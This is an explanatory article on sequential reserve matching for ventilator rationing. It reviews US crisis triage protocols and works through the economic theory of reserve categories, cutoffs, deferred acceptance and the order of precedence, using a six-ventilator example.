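# Sequential reserve matching for ventilator rationing

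## Ventilator triage and the limits of a single priority list

Sequential reserve matching is a method for deciding which patients receive a scarce medical treatment, such as a ventilator. Most US states with plans for such shortages rank all patients on one list and treat from the top down. Under sequential reserve matching, a hospital instead divides its supply into categories, gives each category its own ranking of patients, and fills the categories one after another. Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues proposed the method for ventilators in *Leaving No Ethical Value Behind* (April 2020), during the first wave of COVID-19. They were responding to problems that writers of triage rules had struggled with for more than a decade.

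A ventilator is a machine that pushes air, usually enriched with oxygen, into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. It keeps the patient alive while the lungs recover. A patient with respiratory failure who needs a ventilator but cannot get one will almost certainly die.

In March 2020 the United States had between 72,000 and 82,000 full-featured ventilators, counting the national stockpile, and roughly 100,000 simpler ones. Pathak and colleagues compare these figures with a federal projection of 21 million hospital admissions and Italian evidence that 10 to 25 per cent of admitted patients would need a ventilator, which together imply roughly two to five million ventilated patients. They would not all have arrived at once, but the median patient would have occupied a machine for 10 to 14 days, according to Han and Koch (2020), in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations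 in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. Many of the machines were also already in use. New York's planners estimated that hospitals there use 85 per cent of their ventilators in normal times. The state could not solve the shortage just by buying more, because every extra machine needs trained staff to run it.

Doctors in northern Italy were rationing intensive care by then. New York City mostly avoided the feared shortage. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a single case of ventilator rationing there in spring 2020. The American rules described below have therefore mostly not been used in practice.

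Hospitals normally fill intensive-care beds in the order in which patients arrive, and doctors do not take a ventilator from one patient, against that patient's wishes, to give it to another. Crisis standards of care suspend both practices. They are official guidance, usually from a US state, on how hospitals may depart from normal care in an emergency. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Crisis Standards of Care Planning Guidance for the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) describes them as a last stage. A hospital first uses its usual space, staff and supplies, then stretches them while still giving equivalent care, for instance by turning recovery rooms into intensive-care rooms. Crisis standards apply only when stretching is no longer enough. Such guidance usually contains a triage protocol, the written rules that decide who gets a scarce treatment. In Massachusetts, a triage officer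 who is not treating the patient applies the protocol, so that the bedside doctor does not have to choose.

### What the protocols try to achieve

Public health usually starts from the aim of saving the most lives, which in practice means favouring patients with a better chance of leaving hospital alive. White, Katz and colleagues (2009), in *Who Should Receive Life Support During a Public Health Emergency?*, accepted this aim but thought it insufficient on its own, and wanted protocols to save the most life-years as well. Of two 60-year-old women with the same chance of surviving the acute illness, the one without other serious disease can expect to live longer afterwards, so she would get priority under this principle.

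They also argued for the life-cycle principle, which favours younger patients because they have had the least opportunity to live through life's stages. Counting life-years to get the largest total benefit often favours the same person. But the life-cycle principle is meant to give people equal shares of a whole life, so it would favour a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old even if illness had left them with the same number of years to live.

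Instrumental value is a patient's ability to help others during the emergency. A nurse who recovers, for example, may return to work and save more patients. White and colleagues distinguished this from general social worth, which a Seattle committee had considered when it rationed the first dialysis machines, causing public outrage. They also doubted that instrumental value applied to ventilators, because an influenza pandemic would probably be short and recovery from respiratory failure slow, so few workers would return in time to help.

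That doubt does not affect the argument from reciprocity, which holds that the community owes the nurse something because she accepted a risk for others, whether or not she returns to work.

Finally, equal treatment means giving patients in similar positions the same chance, most obviously through a lottery. New York's planners rejected first come, first served, which can look equally neutral, because it penalises patients who lack reliable transport or delay seeking care out of distrust of hospitals. Joebges and Biller-Andorno (2020), in *Ethics guidelines on COVID-19 triage*, compared guidelines from European professional bodies in six countries and found that none argued for either method and all took prognosis into account.

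### New York's tiers and the White point table

American protocols commonly estimate the chance of survival with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA score. A clinician grades six organ systems (lungs, liver, brain, kidneys, blood clotting and blood pressure) from 0 to 4 and adds the grades, so totals run from 0 to 24, with higher totals for sicker patients. In three imaginary cases from White and colleagues, a score of 4 goes with a roughly 90 per cent chance of survival to discharge, 10 with 50 per cent and 12 with 30 per cent. Intensive-care specialists devised the score in 1994 to describe organ failure, and how well it predicts death is in dispute. Even so, 19 states based their ventilator rankings on it, according to *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2023), the later journal version of the proposal by Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues.

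New York's 2015 guideline, the work of a state task force on medical ethics and law, relies on SOFA almost alone. Han and Koch, who were both affiliated with the task force, describe three steps. A triage officer or committee first excludes patients whose condition means immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. The remaining patients each receive a colour. Red, the highest priority, goes to patients with a SOFA score below 7, yellow to those with scores from 8 to 11, and blue to those with higher scores. Green marks patients who can wait or go home. (The task force left a score of exactly 7 without a colour. Walsh and colleagues had to fill the gap when they simulated the guideline, and chose red.)

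The third step is a series of time trials. Staff recalculate the score 48 and 120 hours after a patient goes on the ventilator, then every 48 hours. A patient who is not improving enough drops to a lower colour and may lose the machine to someone else. Officers withdraw ventilators from blue patients first, and from yellow patients only when no blue patients remain. If a tier has more patients than there are machines, and clinical evidence doesn't distinguish between them, a lottery decides who gets one. The task force gave no weight to occupation or advanced age, though it allowed youth to break a tie between a child and an adult.

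This is a priority system: a rule that ranks all patients on one list, here in broad tiers, and allocates every unit from the top of it. White and colleagues objected that ranking by short-term survival alone leaves out too much. Their alternative is a priority point system, in which the list comes from adding up points. Pathak and colleagues reproduce a version of it:

| Principle | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
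|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving the most lives (SOFA score) | Below 6 | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 | Above 12 |
| Saving the most life-years (other illnesses) | None | Minor | Major | Severe; death likely within a year |
| Life-cycle principle (age) | 12 to 40 | 41 to 60 | 61 to 74 | Over 74 |

The patient with the lowest point total goes first. Suppose one ventilator is free and two patients need it. The first is a woman of 45 with no other illness and a SOFA score of 11. She gets 3 points for her SOFA score, 1 for her general health and 2 for her age, which makes 6. The second is a man of 70 with major heart disease and a SOFA score of 5. He gets 1, 3 and 3, which makes 7, so the woman receives the ventilator.

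In New York the man would have received the ventilator, since his score puts him in the red tier and hers puts her in yellow. On the rough odds above, his chance of leaving hospital alive is not far below 90 per cent, while hers is between 30 and 50. Under the point table, the hospital instead chooses the younger patient, who is less likely to survive but would probably gain more years if she did. Whether that is right depends on how much the extra years should count.

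Several hundred US hospitals had adopted a version of this table by the start of the pandemic, and more than half the states used a point system of one kind or the other.

### Four complaints against a single list

Pathak and colleagues trace four complaints about these protocols to one feature they share, which is that the same ranking governs every unit.

A committee that combines several principles into one ranking has to put unlike values on one scale. The principles do not determine how many steps of organ failure equal twenty years of age. If the committee that scored the two patients above had counted SOFA points double, the woman would have had 9 points and the man 8, and the ventilator would have gone to him. White and colleagues reasonably called their table illustrative, but a hospital that adopts it has to rank patients by its numbers. Massachusetts had a similar difficulty with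 children. Its committee held that adult scoring systems do not apply to them, so it wrote a separate table based largely on a specialist's estimate of survival. Triage officers were then to place the totals from both tables on the same list, which treated a child's 3 and an adult's 3 as equivalent. New York's guideline largely avoids this problem, but only because the task force left out most of the other values.

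A priority score also cannot guarantee the make-up of the group that gets treated. A committee might want disabled patients to receive ventilators in proportion to their share of the population, but a score depends only on the individual patient's attributes, and the proportion of ventilators that goes to disabled patients also depends on who else is waiting. Suppose the committee gives disabled patients priority by taking one point off their scores. They may receive far more than their share of ventilators on a day when they happen to be less ill than the other patients, and none on a day when they are sicker. The committee can adjust the deduction, but it has to guess the right size each time.

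The oldest complaint concerns health workers. On a single list, any preference for a group applies to every ventilator, so a large group with a strong preference can take the whole supply. Michigan's planners accepted that risk and gave essential personnel priority. A Minnesota working group refused to do so in 2010, because key workers might need so many ventilators that they "would use most, if not all, of the short supply". New York's task force recognised a case for giving frontline workers some insurance, but it also refused them priority. It feared that in some communities only health workers would obtain ventilators, which "may leave no ventilators for community members, including children".

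A list gave neither committee a way to cap the number of ventilators that workers could receive, which was reason enough for concern even if they thought this outcome was unlikely. Pathak and colleagues think this pushed states towards opposite policies on a question where many people would have preferred something in between.

As an apparent compromise, some planners favoured a group only when breaking ties. How much this helps the group depends on how many patients tie. Where each patient has a fine-grained score, ties are rare and the preference hardly matters. With tiers as broad as New York's, it could matter a great deal. If forty red patients need ten ventilators and ten of the forty are health workers, a tie-breaker for health workers gives them all ten. In June 2020, Arizona's planners listed several factors that might separate patients with equal scores, including being a child,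 a first responder or health worker, the only carer of a dependant, or pregnant, but did not explain what to do when the factors favoured different patients.

Massachusetts wanted to give health workers preference but never settled what form it would take. Under the guidance that the Massachusetts Department of Public Health (2020) issued on 7 April, adults receive between 1 and 8 points for their SOFA score and other illnesses, with age as a tie-breaker. A pregnant patient whose fetus could survive outside the womb has two points subtracted from her total. People whose work is vital to the public health response should have "heightened priority", but the guidance attaches no number to this.

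If a nurse with 5 points and an accountant with 3 both need the last ventilator, a three-point reduction would put the nurse ahead, but a one-point reduction or a tie-breaker would not. A triage officer could not have known from the document which of these the committee meant.

In a revision dated 20 April, the department kept the sentence and added that hospitals may consider such work when neither score nor age separates patients. This addressed ties but left unclear whether "heightened priority" meant anything more. The department removed the provision in October 2020. Pathak and colleagues suspect that the vague wording hid a failure to agree. The removal is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it.

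The last complaint is that a single list can leave some patients with no chance at all. Sometimes planners excluded patients openly. Alabama's plan of March 2020 described people with severe or profound mental disabilities as "unlikely candidates for ventilator support", and the state withdrew it in April after a public backlash. White and colleagues had opposed such exclusions years earlier because they imply that some people are not worth saving. They proposed to keep every patient eligible who would receive a ventilator in normal times. But an eligible patient near the bottom of the list still has no chance if enough higher-ranked patients keep arriving for as long as the shortage lasts. Some disability advocates preferred random selection for this reason. A lottery for every ventilator would give everyone a chance, but the hospital would have to ignore differences in prognosis and would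 very likely save fewer lives.

### The proposal to divide the supply

Parag Pathak of MIT and Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez of Boston College are economists who study allocation rules. In an April 2020 paper, they kept the idea of ranking patients but no longer required a single ranking for all units. They called this a reserve system. A committee divides the units into categories, decides how many units each category has, and ranks patients separately for each category. The division is only for accounting, so no particular machine belongs to any category. A priority system is a reserve system with only one category.

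A hospital with 20 ventilators might assign 4 to a category that ranks health workers above everyone else, 14 to a category open to all patients and ranked by SOFA score, and 2 to a lottery among all patients. Health workers compete for the other 16 on the same terms as everybody else, so they cannot get the entire supply through the preference alone, which is what Minnesota and New York had feared. If at least 4 health workers need ventilators, at least 4 will get them, however sick the other patients are. The lottery gives every patient some chance, though it modestly lowers expected survival. If only one health worker needs a ventilator, the other three in the health worker category go to other patients. Pathak and colleagues call this a soft reserve, and they limited their ventilator proposal to reserves of this kind.

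The committee no longer has to convert a nurse's service into points of organ failure, but it still has to decide that her category gets 4 ventilators rather than 2 or 8, which means judging how much her claim weighs against others. That judgement may be easier to debate in public, because people can see what a number of ventilators means. The economists left it to ethicists, task forces and other affected parties to decide which groups should have categories and how large each category should be.

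Reserve systems were already in use elsewhere. India uses them for government jobs and university places, and Chicago uses them for its selective high schools. In medicine, the US transplant network has since 2014 reserved the best 20 per cent of kidneys from deceased donors for the adults with the longest expected survival after a transplant, and has allocated the rest by points.

Kidneys, though, differ in quality and arrive one at a time, and each has to go to someone quickly. Whether a kidney belongs to the reserve is clear from its quality as soon as it arrives. Ventilators are interchangeable, and a hospital may have several to allocate together. A nurse with a low SOFA score could then qualify through both the health workers' category and the category open to everybody. If she takes a unit reserved for health workers, she leaves an open unit for somebody else, whereas taking an open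 unit leaves the reserved one for another health worker. The committee therefore also has to decide the order in which to fill the categories.

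## How sequential reserve matching works and what it guarantees

Under sequential reserve matching, a committee fixes the order of the categories in advance. Economists call this the order of precedence, and it determines which category a patient's unit counts against when she qualifies for more than one. Pathak and colleagues place the rule in a general model of reserve systems, which they use to describe every allocation that meets a few basic requirements and to show where the sequential allocations fall among them.

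### The model

The model covers one allocation at one moment, so it leaves out patients who arrive while ventilators are in use. A hospital has q identical units of some treatment and a set of patients who each need one unit. It divides the units among categories. Category c gets r_c units, and these numbers add up to q. For the hospital that divided 20 ventilators among health workers, all patients and a lottery, q is 20 and r_c is 4, 14 and 2 respectively.

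The categories exist only for accounting, so a nurse who receives a ventilator through the health workers' category can use any free machine. If that category had 4 units left, it now has 3.

Each category c has its own ranking, π_c, which lists the patients and a dividing line, ∅, in strict order. Only patients above the line can receive the category's units, even if some are left over. Since the ranking has no ties, a hospital whose protocol sorts patients into broad tiers must hold a lottery within each tier before matching starts. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (Aziz and Brandl, 2021) later extended the model to rankings with ties.

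The model lets each category rank patients independently, so one could use SOFA scores, another age, and another a lottery. Earlier economic theory on reserves had mostly assumed a single underlying ranking, which some categories adjusted to favour a particular group. Pathak and colleagues wanted a more general model because they doubted that every ethical principle could be expressed as an adjustment to one ranking. German university admissions provided a precedent, with up to a fifth of places depending on waiting time, up to another fifth on school-leaving grades, and the rest on each university's own criteria.

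The process produces a matching μ, which assigns each patient i either a category c, written μ(i) = c, or nothing, written μ(i) = ∅. No category c may serve more than r_c patients. The category that a patient's unit comes from matters to other patients because it determines which units remain for them. Economists had usually recorded only who received a unit, since a patient on a ventilator has no reason to care which category it came from.

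Sometimes the law also depends on the category. India reserves a share of government jobs for the Scheduled Castes, groups that have historically suffered discrimination. A 1992 Supreme Court judgment requires that any member of these groups who takes a reserved job have a lower merit score than everyone who takes an unreserved one. Checking whether an employer has obeyed this rule requires knowing which type of job each person took, as well as who was hired.

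### Soft and hard reserves

Most reserve systems in use are simpler than the model allows. They start from a baseline priority order, a single ranking of all patients, for instance by expected survival. The unreserved category is open to everyone and uses this order unchanged. A preferential category ranks its beneficiaries, such as health workers, above everyone else and keeps the baseline order within each of the two groups. If the baseline ranks patients with lower SOFA scores higher, then in the health workers' category a nurse with a score of 11 ranks above an accountant with a score of 3, but below a paramedic with a score of 5.

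If units are left after all the health workers have one, whether the accountant can receive one depends on where the line ∅ falls. In a soft reserve, it falls below everyone, so all patients are eligible and spare units go to non-beneficiaries in baseline order. In a hard reserve, it falls directly below the last beneficiary, so spare units go unused. The United States has used a hard reserve for H-1B work visas, some of which only applicants with advanced degrees can receive, but an unused visa does little harm compared with an unused ventilator.

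### Filling the categories one at a time

Suppose a committee has chosen the categories, their sizes, their rankings and an order of precedence. A triage officer then proceeds as follows.

1. The officer goes down the ranking of the first category and gives its units to the highest-ranked eligible patients. If it has more units than eligible patients, all of those patients receive one.
2. The officer removes these patients from the pool.
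3. The officer fills the second category in the same way, using its own ranking and only the patients who remain.
4. The officer repeats this for each later category until the last one is done.

When the economists took the idea to doctors, they stressed how close it is to an ordinary priority system. According to Sönmez (2023), in *Minimalist Market Design*, their new collaborators from medical ethics suggested the name "categorized priority system" because it sounded like a small change to something hospitals already knew.

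In a hypothetical example, a hospital has six ventilators and ten patients. The patients are numbered in baseline order, from P1, who would have the strongest claim on a single list, to P10, who would have the weakest. P2, P4, P8 and P9 are health workers. The committee puts two ventilators into a soft reserve for health workers and leaves the other four unreserved.

| Category | Units | Ranking, highest first |
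|---|---|---|
| Health worker reserve | 2 | P2, P4, P8, P9, P1, P3, P5, P6, P7, P10 |
| Unreserved | 4 | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5, P6, P7, P8, P9, P10 |

If the reserve comes first in the order of precedence, its two units go to P2 and P4, who rank highest for them. The officer then assigns the four unreserved units by going down the baseline order, skipping P2 and P4 because they already have ventilators. These units go to P1, P3, P5 and P6. P7, P8, P9 and P10 do not receive ventilators.

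The six ventilators went to P1 to P6, the same patients who would have received them under a single list. Two health workers were already among the top six, so filling a reserve of two first changed nothing. If the health workers had been sicker and ranked P7 to P10, the officer would have given the reserve units to P7 and P8 and the unreserved units to P1 to P4. P5 and P6 would then have lost the ventilators they would have received under a single list.

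Whether the reserve is soft or hard doesn't matter in either version, because there are enough health workers to use all the reserved units. Suppose instead that P2 is the only health worker. With a soft reserve, P2 receives one reserved unit and P1, the highest-ranked of the remaining patients, receives the other. The unreserved units go to P3, P4, P5 and P6, so all six ventilators are in use. With a hard reserve, only P2 can receive a reserved unit. The unreserved units go to P1, P3, P4 and P5, and P6 probably dies even though a working ventilator is unused.

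### Three requirements

Pathak and colleagues ask that any matching meet three conditions. As far as they know, every real-life reserve system requires all three, explicitly or implicitly.

*Compliance with eligibility requirements* means that a patient receives a unit only through a category for which she is eligible. In symbols, if μ(i) = c, then i ranks above ∅ in π_c. Under soft reserves this holds automatically.

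*Non-wastefulness* means that no category has an unused ventilator while a patient eligible for that category goes without one. Under soft reserves, the hospital must use every ventilator unless every patient already has one. Under hard reserves, the condition is much weaker than its name suggests. The idle ventilator in the last example does not violate it, because P6 was not eligible for that ventilator.

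*Respect of priorities* means that if one patient receives a unit through category c and another patient receives nothing, the first ranks above the second in c. Aziz and Brandl note that economists who study school admissions call this condition the absence of justified envy. In the first run of the six-ventilator example, P8 would not be justified in envying P6. P8 is a health worker and ranks above P6 in the reserve, but P6 holds an unreserved unit, where the baseline order applies and P6 comes first. P8 also has no claim on the reserve units, because P2 and P4 are health workers with better baseline positions.

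Sequential reserve matching always meets all three conditions. The officer gives units only to eligible patients. If an eligible patient receives no unit, she was still in the pool whenever the officer filled a category for which she was eligible, and the category's units ran out before her turn. Each of those categories is therefore full, and everyone who received a unit through one of them ranks above her in that category.

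Aziz and Brandl also require that a patient who would go without a ventilator cannot obtain one by hiding a fact that makes her eligible for a category, or by lowering her rank in some other way. Sequential matching meets this condition, so a nurse, for example, cannot lose a ventilator by declaring her job. If she receives nothing, she ranked too low in every category that the officer filled. Moving her lower still would leave the same patients at the top of each ranking, so every step would go as before and she would still receive nothing.

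Respect of priorities only compares patients who receive units with patients who don't, so it doesn't limit how the hospital divides the successful patients among the categories. In the six-ventilator run, P2 and P4 hold reserve units although they outrank P5 and P6, who hold unreserved ones. This matching meets all three conditions, but the same pattern would break the Indian rule on merit scores. The conditions are minimum requirements, and more than one matching can satisfy them.

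### Cutoffs and the comparison with prices

Many institutions with reserve systems announce the result as a list of cutoffs. A cutoff is the lowest-ranked person who gets a unit through a category that is full. Chicago's selective high schools, Brazilian universities and Indian government recruiters publish their cutoffs as exam or merit scores, and the cutoffs for H-1B visas between 2006 and 2008 were application arrival dates. In the six-ventilator run, the cutoff is P4 for the reserve and P6 for the unreserved category.

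Pathak and colleagues compare cutoffs to prices. In a market, prices determine which goods each buyer can afford, and economists call the affordable goods the buyer's budget set. A patient's rank takes the place of money here. Her budget set consists of the categories in which she ranks at or above the cutoff:

B_i(f) = {c : i ranks at or above f_c in π_c}

where f_c is the cutoff for category c and f is the list of all the cutoffs. If a category has units left over, its cutoff is the eligibility line ∅, so any eligible patient can afford it. No cutoff may lie below that line, just as prices in the usual theory may not be negative.

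With the reserve cutoff at P4 and the unreserved cutoff at P6, the budget sets of P2 and P4 contain both categories. The budget sets of P1, P3, P5 and P6 contain only the unreserved category, because these patients rank below P4 in the reserve. The budget sets of P7, P8, P9 and P10 are empty.

A *cutoff equilibrium* is a list of cutoffs and a matching that together meet two conditions. First, every patient with a nonempty budget set receives a unit through one of the categories in it, and every other patient receives nothing. Second, any category with unused units has the cutoff ∅. Similarly, in a market equilibrium, buyers get the best thing they can afford, and unsold goods have a price of zero. (Patients are indifferent between categories, so any category in a patient's budget set counts as the best.) The six-ventilator run meets both conditions.

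Pathak and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that a matching meets the three requirements if and only if some set of cutoffs forms a cutoff equilibrium with it.

Given a matching that meets the requirements, we can set the cutoff of each full category at the lowest-ranked patient who received a unit through it, and the cutoff of every other category at ∅. Every patient with a unit then clears the cutoff of the category she received it through. If that category is full, she ranks at least as high as its lowest-ranked recipient, and if it isn't, she only needs to be eligible, which she is. A patient without a unit clears no cutoff. If she cleared the cutoff of a full category, she would rank above someone who received a unit through it, which respect of priorities rules out. If she cleared the cutoff of a category with units to spare, she would be eligible for an idle unit, which non-wastefulness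 rules out.

The converse starts from a cutoff equilibrium. Each patient with a unit ranks at or above the cutoff of the category she received it through, and no cutoff lies below the eligibility line, so she is eligible for that category. Each patient without a unit has an empty budget set, so she ranks below every cutoff. If she is eligible for a category, she ranks above ∅ there. The cutoff above her must then be a patient rather than ∅, so the category must be full. Everyone who received one of its units ranks at or above the cutoff, and therefore above her.

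In 1999 Michel Balinski and Sönmez proved a similar result for school places. They showed that an assignment of students to schools is free of justified envy exactly when a list of cutoff scores supports it. The 2023 theorem covers categories of identical units, including units for which some patients are ineligible, and addresses waste as well as envy.

In practice, the theorem makes a hospital's allocation easy to check. P8's family needs to know only P8's position in the two rankings and the two cutoffs. P8 ranks below P4 in the reserve and below P6 in the baseline order, so the hospital followed its rules. A family could not use the cutoffs to check whether a doctor scored the patient's kidneys correctly or whether the committee should have ranked patients by SOFA score. A hospital also could not announce the cutoffs a week ahead, because they depend on who else needs a ventilator, much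 as a market-clearing price depends on who is buying.

One matching can sometimes fit several lists of cutoffs. Suppose that P2 and P4 were the only health workers among the ten. The first run would come out the same, with P4 as the lowest-ranked patient to receive a reserve unit. But the officer could lower the reserve's cutoff from P4 as far as P6 without creating any new claims, because the patients this would add, P1, P3, P5 and P6, already have unreserved ventilators. Pathak and colleagues show that the possible cutoffs for each category always form an unbroken range. They use the highest cutoff in the range, which reflects how hard it was to get a unit through that category. The lower cutoffs are possible only because some patients received units through other categories.

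### Every acceptable matching comes from deferred acceptance

Theorem 1 is a test for a finished matching, but an officer with ten patients and six ventilators also needs a method for finding one. Pathak and colleagues took their method from the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley, who in 1962 studied how to match students with colleges. Gale and Shapley wanted a stable matching, in which no student and college would both prefer each other to what they had. Their method is called deferred acceptance because every acceptance is provisional until the end.

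Unlike students choosing among colleges, patients have no preferences among categories, so Pathak and colleagues give each patient an artificial order of preference over the categories for which she is eligible. They then run the method as if these preferences were real.

In the first round, each patient applies to the category at the top of her artificial list. The officer provisionally gives each category's units to the applicants who rank highest in that category and rejects the rest. In the next round, each rejected patient applies to the next category on her list. The officer compares the new applicants with the patients who provisionally hold that category's units, keeps the highest-ranked, and rejects the others, who may include patients accepted earlier. The assignments become final once there are no more rejections.

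In the example with six ventilators, suppose P2, P8 and P9 list the reserve first, while everyone else, including the health worker P4, lists the unreserved category first. In the first round, P2, P8 and P9 apply to the reserve. It has two units, so the officer keeps P2 and P8 and rejects P9. The other seven patients apply to the unreserved category, and the officer keeps P1, P3, P4 and P5 and rejects P6, P7 and P10. In the second round, the rejected patients try the other category. P9 ranks below all four patients who hold unreserved units, and P6, P7 and P10 rank below both health workers who hold reserve units. The officer rejects all four again, and the process ends because they have nowhere left to apply.

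This time P8 gets a ventilator and P6 does not. The matching still meets the three requirements. P6 ranks below P5 in the baseline order and below P8 in the reserve, so P6 has no justified complaint against either.

Pathak and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that a matching meets the three requirements if and only if deferred acceptance produces it for some set of artificial preferences. One half of the proof traces the steps of deferred acceptance. A patient who ends up with nothing has applied to every category for which she is eligible, and each category's officer rejected her because higher-ranked patients filled all the units. In later rounds, those patients can be replaced only by others who rank higher still, so at the end all those units are in use and their holders all outrank her.

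The other half of the proof starts with any matching that meets the requirements and constructs preferences that produce it. Each successful patient ranks first the category that serves her in the matching, and the unsuccessful patients can have any preferences. In the first round, every successful patient applies to her own category, and there is room for all of them. The unsuccessful patients apply too. Because the matching is non-wasteful, any category for which they are eligible is full, and because it respects priorities, all of that category's holders rank above them. The officer therefore rejects them at each attempt, and the process ends with the original matching.

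With two categories and ten patients, there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to choose the artificial preferences, but they lead to only four matchings. The preference lists of P2 and P4 alone determine which one results. These two patients rank highest in the reserve and are both among the top four in the baseline order, so the officer can never reject either of them, whichever category they try first.

| P2 applies first to | P4 applies first to | Reserve units go to | Unreserved units go to |
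|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Reserve | P2, P4 | P1, P3, P5, P6 |
| Reserve | Unreserved | P2, P8 | P1, P3, P4, P5 |
| Unreserved | Reserve | P4, P8 | P1, P2, P3, P5 |
| Unreserved | Unreserved | P8, P9 | P1, P2, P3, P4 |

P1 to P4 receive ventilators in every row. The artificial preferences of P2 and P4 affect only other patients, by determining which two of P5, P6, P8 and P9 are treated.

Pathak and colleagues describe Proposition 1 as a concrete procedure for calculating all the acceptable matchings. Aziz and Brandl object that this is hardly practical. With |C| categories and n patients who are eligible for all of them, there are (|C|!)^n sets of preferences to try, or about 6 × 10^20 for five categories and ten patients. Running the method on one set is quick, so the difficulty is searching through all of them for the best result. Aziz and Brandl also show that, under hard reserves,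 some sets of preferences leave a unit idle that others would have used. Both objections are sound, but they don't refute the proposition, which is mainly useful for showing how much freedom the three requirements leave. A hospital that wants to run the method still has to decide where the artificial preferences come from.

### One order for all patients

Deferred acceptance produces the sequential reserve matching when every patient's artificial preferences rank the categories in order of precedence (c1, c2, c3 and so on), leaving out any for which she is not eligible. This is Proposition 2 of Pathak and colleagues.

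To see why, suppose that ineligible patients also apply and receive automatic rejections, which does not change the result. In the first round, everybody applies to c1, and the officer keeps the highest-ranked patients. The rest apply to c2 in the second round, and those rejected there apply to c3 in the third. Because all of a category's applicants apply in the same round, no provisional holder faces a new rival, and each acceptance is final as soon as the officer makes it. This is the same as filling c1, removing the successful patients, and then filling c2 from the rest.

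In the six-ventilator example, the first row of the table shows the sequential matching that fills the reserve first. The last row shows the one that fills the unreserved units first, which gives ventilators to P8 and P9 instead of P5 and P6. No order of the two categories produces the middle two rows, because in each of them the officer considers P2 for the categories in one order and P4 in the other.

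Pathak and colleagues accept that the middle rows meet their three requirements. They set such matchings aside on grounds of procedural fairness, which requires that a hospital be able to justify how it reaches its decision. They argue that a hospital may find it hard to justify why an officer considered one essential worker for an unreserved unit first and a similar worker for a reserved unit first.

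In the second row of the table, P8 has a ventilator and P6 does not because the officer tried P2 in the reserve first and P4 in the unreserved category first. P2 and P4 are both health workers who are certain to be treated either way, so the choice makes no difference to them. The officer would have no reason to give P6's family. Worse, an officer who could choose which category to try first for P4 after seeing the patients could pick between P6 and P8 without breaking any of the three requirements. Fixing a single order in advance removes that discretion.

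It also limits the committee's flexibility less than it might seem. If the committee wanted the result in the second row, where one extra health worker receives treatment, it could split the reserve into two categories of one unit each and place one before the unreserved units and the other after them. P2 would receive the first reserve unit, P1, P3, P4 and P5 would receive the unreserved units, and P8 would receive the last reserve unit. This matches the outcome in the second row, but the officer now considers every patient for the categories in the same order.

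The argument applies to differences that nobody can explain. It is weaker against rules that send different groups through the categories in different orders for a stated reason. *Overlapping Reserves without a Common Priority* (Doğan, Imamura and Yenmez, 2026) describes such rules in Chile's national school admissions system. Some schools have places for high academic achievers as well as places for disadvantaged pupils. The system considers new applicants for the academic places before the disadvantaged places, but uses the opposite order for pupils who already attend the school. It generally considers applicants for disadvantaged places before regular places, but reverses this order for pupils who have a sibling at the school and are not disadvantaged themselves. Because siblings have a high priority for the disadvantaged places, this exception keeps some of those places free for disadvantaged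 children.

A parent could learn these rules and check that the system had followed them, so Chile's orders are not arbitrary in the way the middle rows of the table are, although they are harder to follow than a single order. A hospital that wanted to treat groups differently in this way would need to defend each exception publicly, and probably quickly.

Doğan and colleagues also give a reason other than simplicity for using a single order. They consider one school with two reserves and no other places. In the simplest conflict, each reserve has one place. One applicant qualifies for both reserves and ranks first in each, and two others each qualify for a different reserve. The school will admit the first applicant either way, but the reserve it uses determines which of the other two gets in.

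Suppose the school always resolves conflicts of this kind through the same reserve, whoever the applicants are. Suppose also that it fills as many reserved places as it can, respects priorities, and does not change its decisions when a rejected applicant withdraws or when an applicant loses a qualification that the school did not use. Doğan and colleagues prove that the school must then admit the same applicants in every case as it would under one fixed order of the two reserves. A committee that meets the other conditions and wants to be consistent in the simplest cases will therefore follow a fixed order in effect, even if it never writes one down.

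The theorem applies to sequential reserve matching only with a qualification. Under the fixed-order rule of Doğan and colleagues, a school gives an applicant a place only if it can still fill the largest possible number of reserved places. The triage officer in the ventilator procedure makes no such check, which can matter when patients qualify for several preferential categories. The theorem therefore supports using a single order, but not filling the categories without looking ahead. It also lets the school choose either of the two possible orders.

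## Why the order of the categories changes who is treated

A committee that accepts a single order of precedence still has to choose which order to use. The six-ventilator example has only two possible orders, and the choice between them determines whether P5 and P6 or P8 and P9 receive ventilators.

### Minimum guarantees and over-and-above reserves

The two-unit reserve for health workers made no difference to who got a ventilator when the officer filled it first. Suppose the officer starts with the four unreserved units instead. They go to P1, P2, P3 and P4, the top four in the baseline order. P2 and P4 are health workers, but they hold unreserved units, so both reserved units go to P8 and P9, the only health workers still waiting. Four health workers receive ventilators instead of two, and P5 and P6 go without, although the committee has not changed the size of the reserve or anyone's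 ranking.

Economists call a reserve that is filled before the unreserved units a *minimum guarantee*. It matters only if the group would otherwise get fewer units than the reserve contains. A reserve that is filled after the unreserved units is an *over-and-above reserve*, because it adds to the unreserved units the group gets. The table shows how many of the four health workers receive one of the six ventilators under each type of reserve.

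| Units in the reserve | Minimum guarantee | Over-and-above reserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

A minimum guarantee requires four reserved units to provide ventilators to the same six patients as an over-and-above reserve with two. The officer gives the four reserved units to P2, P4, P8 and P9 and the two unreserved units to P1 and P3.

Suppose there is one preferential category, with enough beneficiaries to use all its reserved ventilators. Let q be the total number of ventilators and r the number reserved. Let k be the number of beneficiaries among the top q patients in the baseline order, and j the number among the top q − r. Beneficiaries get k or r ventilators, whichever is larger, under a minimum guarantee, and j + r under an over-and-above reserve. The last r places in the top q can hold at most r beneficiaries, so k is at most j + r, and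 beneficiaries never get fewer ventilators under an over-and-above reserve than under a minimum guarantee.

Sometimes both orders give the same result. If the health workers were P7 to P10, none of them would get an unreserved unit, and the officer would treat P1 to P4, P7 and P8 whichever category came first. The order matters when some beneficiaries of the reserve could get a unit without it.

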